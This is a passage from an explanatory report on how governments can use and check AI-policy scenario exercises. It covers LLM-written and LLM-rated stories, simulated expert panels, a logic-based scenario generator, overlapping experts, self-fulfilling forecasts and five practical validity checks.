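In the 2026 study, o3-mini both rewrote the stories and rated them. A model may rate its own writing more highly, but Barnett and colleagues argue that this would raise every package's score and leave the ranking unchanged, which is true only if the bias is equally strong for every package. They also had two Claude models rate stories. These gave lower ratings overall, but the differences between their ratings of the original and rewritten versions did not vary significantly from o3-mini's.

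This is reassuring about the judge's ratings, but it doesn't test o3-mini's assumptions about what the laws achieve, because those were already written into the stories every judge read. In one original story about unemployment, a journalist named Jenna has lost her job to AI. In the rewritten version, publishers limit their use of AI and strengthen the human element in journalism. Jenna still doesn't have her old job back, but she drinks her coffee over a newspaper full of warm, human writing. A reader might well find this version less severe, although the harm being rated has hardly changed.

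An analyst can check for this with a placebo. The ministry could have the model rewrite a story as if parliament had passed a law that only renames the ministry. If severity falls by half a point, the drop from a real clause is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than that.

A model can also influence which measures people suggest. The public suggested its measures after reading stories by GPT-4, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that more complex stories by human authors might have prompted more creative ideas. If the ministry's model never writes about a developer moving abroad, readers may not think to suggest a measure against it.

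### Simulated expert panels

Ross and Ross also replaced the experts, using a single Gemini model to play the five who supplied the scores for their cross-impact balance of Germany's energy transition. The model then played ten stakeholders who chose one pathway to 2050 from the results, and three modellers who turned that pathway into numbers such as a carbon price. The prompts told the experts to criticise each other and not to agree too quickly, but the experts had to reach one conclusion on every item.

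The main advantages are speed and a complete record. Ross and Ross estimate that the procedure takes days instead of months. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, and a critic can look up the reason for any score in them. A planner can also change the panel and rerun the procedure.

Ross and Ross present the study as a proof of concept and report no comparison with a human panel, so it shows that the procedure runs but not that its judgements are good. Five roles played by one model share its knowledge and blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts, which would help to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

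The stakeholder vote reveals less about conflict than it seems to, because the ten stakeholders gave different weights to criteria such as feasibility and equity but all used the same scores for the pathways. Averaging their ten totals therefore gives the same ranking as averaging their weights and calculating one total. A pathway that households would hate can win without its total showing their opposition. The panel also had instructions to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, so its choice of such a pathway is not evidence that real stakeholders would choose it.

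A panel on AI policy would be harder to simulate well than one on energy. Energy experts have published for decades on how grids, prices and permits affect one another, but the ministry would be asking about events with no precedent.

### Stories that are too similar

Language models tend to repeat the same few ideas. When Barnett and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten stories about harm to well-being without naming a specific harm, nine involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. Naming each harm in the prompt helped, but GPT-4 still produced usable stories for only 39 of the 50 types. When asked for physical harm, it kept writing about anxiety and paranoia, and it never produced a usable story about discrimination, perhaps because of its safety training. Newer models may do better, but an analyst should count how many types of harm the stories cover before relying on them, because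 stories with the same cause and outcome amount to a single scenario.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) produces varied scenarios by design, without a language model. The analyst lists who can act, what each action requires and changes, and what each actor wants. A logic program then searches all sequences up to a fixed number of events and returns one story for each different outcome. It rejects stories in which an actor has no reason for an action, an event leads to nothing further, or the events change nothing the organisation cares about. It also rejects any story that ends as the organisation already expects, so a planner comparing strategies has to add the expected future back.

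Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on two subjects as if the date were 1 January 2021. For wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, they allowed up to five events and got eight outcomes, in which five of the 15 pairs of countries go to war. Three of those five pairs, and none of the other ten, did fight by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States.

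Five pairs chosen at random would include all three wars about 2 percent of the time. But Iran was already hostile to Israel and the United States on the starting date, and the designers knew what had happened since. They present the exercise as an illustration, not an independent test.

The second subject was disruption on four shipping routes. The program's scenarios included the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed, because a stoppage would have taken more than five events to reach.

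Some stories had the right outcome but the wrong cause. In the Russia and Ukraine story, Ukraine asks Iran for support and threatens Russia before Russia attacks. In the Panama story, a blockage diverts the ships, but the real cause was drought. A planner could use these outcomes to test a strategy but would be unwise to take warning signs from the stories.

The program can combine only the actions on the analyst's list. In the ministry's role-play, a developer offered a party leader a data centre in exchange for a delay. That move would never appear in the program's stories unless somebody had already thought to list it. A language model could suggest additions to the list, which people could then check one by one.

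### Where people are still needed

Barnett and colleagues recommend leaving the important decisions to people. Experts would first remove unworkable measures. The algorithm would then search for packages that reduce harm, experts would estimate their cost, and the public would vote on them. The voters should be a representative sample of the people affected, unlike the online raters in the study.

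The ministry should also have people rate the finalists again. If it keeps 20 packages, including a few random ones and a placebo, with three stories each, there will be 60 stories to rate. The 2026 study paid people $3 to rate six stories, so 36 ratings of each story would cost about $1,080, roughly as much as six to eighteen runs of the search. The raters should not know which packages the model preferred. If they rate the random packages as highly as the preferred ones, the search has found nothing useful.

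Before paying the raters, the ministry should have an industry expert read the stories and mark the sentence where each clause takes effect. In a story about the dormant licence, that might be the sentence where a developer hands over its test results because the law requires it. The expert can then say whether a real developer would do that or train the model abroad instead.

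## Checking whether a scenario exercise can be trusted

The ministry now favours one draft, the dormant licence. Before acting on that result, it should check how good the exercise was. It can't do this by waiting to see which scenario comes true. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) expects the real future to include elements of each of its five 2026 scenarios, so almost no outcome could prove the set wrong. The AI Futures Project can check *AI 2027* against events because it gives dates and numbers, but most scenarios give few of either.

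Planners usually judge scenarios by their qualities instead. Abdelwahed and colleagues collect several criteria from earlier work. A scenario should be possible, internally consistent and informative for the planner's decision, and the scenarios in a set should differ from one another. These criteria exclude bad scenarios, but a set can meet them all and still omit the future that matters. A checklist can also be too easy to pass. Poudyal, who tested universities' AI rules, scored each scenario out of 16 and required at least 12. Every scenario in the final set got 15 or 16. Poudyal accepts that these scores show only that the scenarios followed the protocol.

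### Evidence that scenarios improve decisions

Advocates make strong claims for the method. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls it critical for strategists in times of radical uncertainty. Much of the support is anecdotal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they could not rely on Enron for growth, and had reduced their dependence on it. The credit union survived Enron's collapse in 2001. But such articles seldom mention firms that spent money preparing for a collapse that never came.

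Controlled experiments are rarer. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated that quality themselves.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a laboratory game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. It found that analysing several scenarios helped players switch by making them believe in a new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing. Because the game rewarded switching, the experiment doesn't show whether scenarios would also lead people to abandon a strategy that was working.

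Executives responded similarly in a workshop described in MIT Sloan Management Review. After working through scenarios, they often changed their choices dramatically and tended to prefer more flexible options, but their confidence did not change. The study covered a single use of the method, so it doesn't show whether people who use scenarios for years make better long-term decisions.

The results for forecasting are worse. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the whole field, concludes that the benefits of scenarios for accuracy are "only circumstantial". In one experiment it covers, scenarios made forecasts less accurate and moved production orders further from the best quantity. In another, people who saw a scenario that contradicted their first one became more confident in their original prediction. This suggests that pairing a bleak future with a bright one, which planners often do to make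 readers less confident, can make them more confident instead.

Scenarios therefore seem better at getting people to reconsider their options than at helping them estimate probabilities. The ministry can use its stories to look for new drafts, but it should get its probabilities from people who haven't read the stories.

None of these experiments concerned AI policy. A large government could run one that does by giving two groups of officials the same AI policy problem, having only one group work through scenarios, and asking experts to rate the answers without knowing which group wrote them. The experiment would need about 175 officials in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations.

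### Scenarios that go out of date

GO-Science's two sets of scenarios for 2030 show how quickly AI scenarios become outdated. The office prepared the first set in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit and warned that parts of it might soon be out of date.

| | 2023 set | 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest capability considered | "Call and response" systems under human oversight | Systems that automate many digital tasks but struggle with long, open-ended ones |
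| Slowest scenario | "AI Disappoints": AI struggles with tasks of several steps | "Slow Burn": AI writes nearly all code, and many office workers manage several agents |
| Market trouble in that scenario | An "AI bust" in 2025 | A correction in 2028 |
| Main uncertainties | Five | Six, after the office separated job losses from adoption |

By June 2026, AI systems were already better than the lowest level that GO-Science had considered for 2030, and the lowest score in the new set assumes substantial further progress. A policy that did well in "AI Disappoints" had therefore been tested against a scenario that was now out of date. But the office kept its choice of uncertainties almost unchanged, so an old exercise may be worth updating rather than discarding.

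However, the old scores don't carry over. The 2023 scenario "AI Wild West" scored 3 for capability. Its successor, "Open Frontier", scores 1, even though its AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The new set is also inconsistent about "Slow Burn", which scores 3 for access to models in its narrative but 2 in the annex that compares the two sets.

Scenarios go out of date sooner after publication if they take a long time to write. The 12-hour task length that GO-Science gives for February 2026 was up from 4 minutes in March 2024, a doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, task length grows sixfold in eight months, which is how long the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) took to finish its scenarios. CFG held its structured expert sessions in November 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released a cheap and capable model, and CFG wrote a new ending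 to its "Takeoff" scenario, in which more countries and developers compete. Because CFG wrote this ending after the expert sessions, the most up-to-date part of the set had the least outside scrutiny.

A planner can spot an outdated set of scenarios by comparing the slowest one with the present. If events have already moved further than that scenario describes, the set no longer contains a slow future, and the planner should write one before scoring any strategies.

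### The same experts in many projects

If several teams independently reach similar scenarios, that is evidence that the scenarios are sensible. But teams in this field often consult the same people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, advised CFG and gave feedback on RAND's forecasting report. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who co-wrote the OECD's scenarios, also advised CFG, and GO-Science consulted Docherty for its first set and Hobbs for its second. Anton Korinek, who wrote his own economic scenarios, advised GO-Science on both sets. Convergence Analysis founded an informal network in which researchers criticise each other's scenarios.

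The projects also share numbers. CFG estimated how much computing power the largest training runs will use, and took its upper limits partly from *AI 2027*, so the two projects' similar growth forecasts are mostly the same estimate repeated.

If *k* experts each make errors that correlate with any other expert's at ρ, their average is as informative as the average of

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three.

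The overlap is understandable because few people know this subject well, and in some places it is smaller than it looks. Only four of the 16 outside experts GO-Science names in 2026 also appear in the first set. Employers can matter as much as individuals. Six of the 29 outside experts named in the first set worked for Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose future they were describing. A reader can find most of these links in ten minutes by reading the acknowledgements.

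### Forecasts that change events

Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can change what they describe. A prediction of fast progress attracts money and talent, which may speed up progress, while a pessimistic one may reduce investment. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip. The American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its plans, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

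The effect can be useful, since firms that expect the same pace can coordinate their investments. But it makes a track record hard to interpret. Suppose the ministry estimates a 30 percent chance of a serious AI accident within five years. Parliament is alarmed and tightens the rules, and no accident happens. The estimate may have been correct for a world in which nobody responded. The ministry should therefore write down what it assumed others would do, as in any conditional forecast.

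Publishing a scenario can also help an opponent. If the ministry publishes a scenario in which a developer moves abroad as soon as the licence takes effect, the developer learns that officials believe its threat to leave. The ministry could keep that scenario confidential or publish it with its planned response.

### Models that nobody has reproduced

Many scenarios take their dates from models of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues report that single teams or individuals usually build the influential models, and that other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test different assumptions. For example, the Biological Anchors model estimates when AGI will arrive partly from the computing capacity of the human brain, and estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude. Critics have examined the model's main assumptions, but no rival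 research programmes like those in climate science have developed around it.

Nobody can check these models against the arrival of AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived by any widely accepted definition. Older predictions are not encouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline forecasts that could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts' or from past predictions that had failed.

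Their own report should be read with similar care. They argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and computing models all show it independently. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence. Language models also did the primary drafting of the report, directed by researchers who checked the facts and revised the text. A planner who relies on one of its numbers should look up the original source.

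### Whether to attach probabilities

GO-Science doesn't report how likely its scenarios are, and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility rather than about which was most probable. Sarma and colleagues also advise against debating precise probabilities. Scenario planning itself developed out of RAND's post-war systems analysis in response to the limitations of probability in decision-making, according to *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008). Its founder, Herman Kahn, knew the mathematical theory of probability well.

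There is a technical reason too. Probabilities add up to 100 percent only if the scenarios exclude one another and cover every possibility, and GO-Science's scenarios do neither.

The argument for assigning probabilities is that a planner can't rank strategies without them when each strategy does best in a different scenario. Even under a rule such as maximin, which doesn't use probabilities, somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. And if a report gives no probabilities, readers will supply their own. Someone who treats GO-Science's five scenarios as equally likely, for example, gives a 40 percent chance to slower progress, 40 percent to continued progress and 20 percent to a takeoff, figures that reflect only how many scenarios the office wrote about each.

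It makes sense for GO-Science to publish its narratives without probabilities, because it writes for every department, and a hospital regulator and a defence ministry need probabilities for different events. Each department should then estimate the few probabilities on which its own choice depends. The ministry's threshold for licensing at once was a 25 percent chance of fast progress, so advisers whose estimates run from 30 to 60 percent don't have to agree, because all of their estimates are above it. CFG's yes-or-no parameters suit this approach better than its narratives do, because most are defined in a way that somebody could later check.

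### Five checks

These checks work best if the team settles its rules before seeing any results. Poudyal froze the scenarios, scoring rules and universities' documents on 20 July 2026 and began scoring the next day, which left no chance to adjust the rules to suit the answers.

1. Have a second team repeat the selection, without telling it what the first team chose. In 2023, GO-Science's experts picked five of 13 combinations. Two teams choosing five at random would have about two in common, and would have four or more in common only 3 percent of the time. If the teams agree on just two, the set depends heavily on who voted. The second team should come from outside the first team's circle, or the two may agree because they share the same assumptions.

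2. Vary the scores and see whether the ranking holds. Suppose the ministry gives fast progress a 40 percent chance and hard alignment a 50 percent chance. On its original scores, licensing at once beats waiting by 1.2 points. That lead disappears if the +14 for fast progress with hard alignment falls to 8, and the story in which the developer trained its model abroad suggested a score of 4. The ministry can also change all the scores at once. If each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, licensing at once wins about 78 percent of the time.

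3. Add a scenario designed to break the preferred strategy, and ask someone who dislikes the strategy to write it. An opponent of the dormant licence might describe a developer that uses a dangerous model only inside the company. The inspectors see nothing to report, so the licence never takes effect. The ministry could respond by requiring developers to report internal use as well. Britain's health department would have benefited from this check. When it adapted GO-Science's scenarios, it kept the three with the most capable AI and dropped "Slow Burn", in which public opposition discourages the use of AI in healthcare. A plan that relies on AI in hospitals could easily fail in that scenario.

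4. Record indicators in advance, with a date and a source for each. An indicator is useful only if it is more likely in some scenarios than in others. Growing use of AI is a poor one, because it happens in all five of GO-Science's scenarios. Suppose instead that AI has a 60 percent chance of doing half of a leading company's research by 2028 if progress is fast, and a 15 percent chance if it is slow. Seeing this happen would raise a 25 percent estimate of fast progress to 57 percent. Public test scores can stop being informative. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the best models went from about 43 percent in 2020 to 86 percent in 2023, and then bunched together in the high 80s. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking results on private tests and the length of tasks that AI can complete.

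5. Ask whether any decision changed. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its first set and that it is in regular demand, which shows that officials find it useful but not that they chose better policies. Its case study of the health department describes the interviews and how the team analysed them, but names no policy that the department changed. The ministry can do better by having each adviser write down a preferred draft, and the reason for it, before the exercise and again afterwards. Its own exercise did change something, since the dormant licence came out of the role-play. If the advisers' preferences stay the same, the exercise may still have been worthwhile, provided they can name a result that would have changed their minds.
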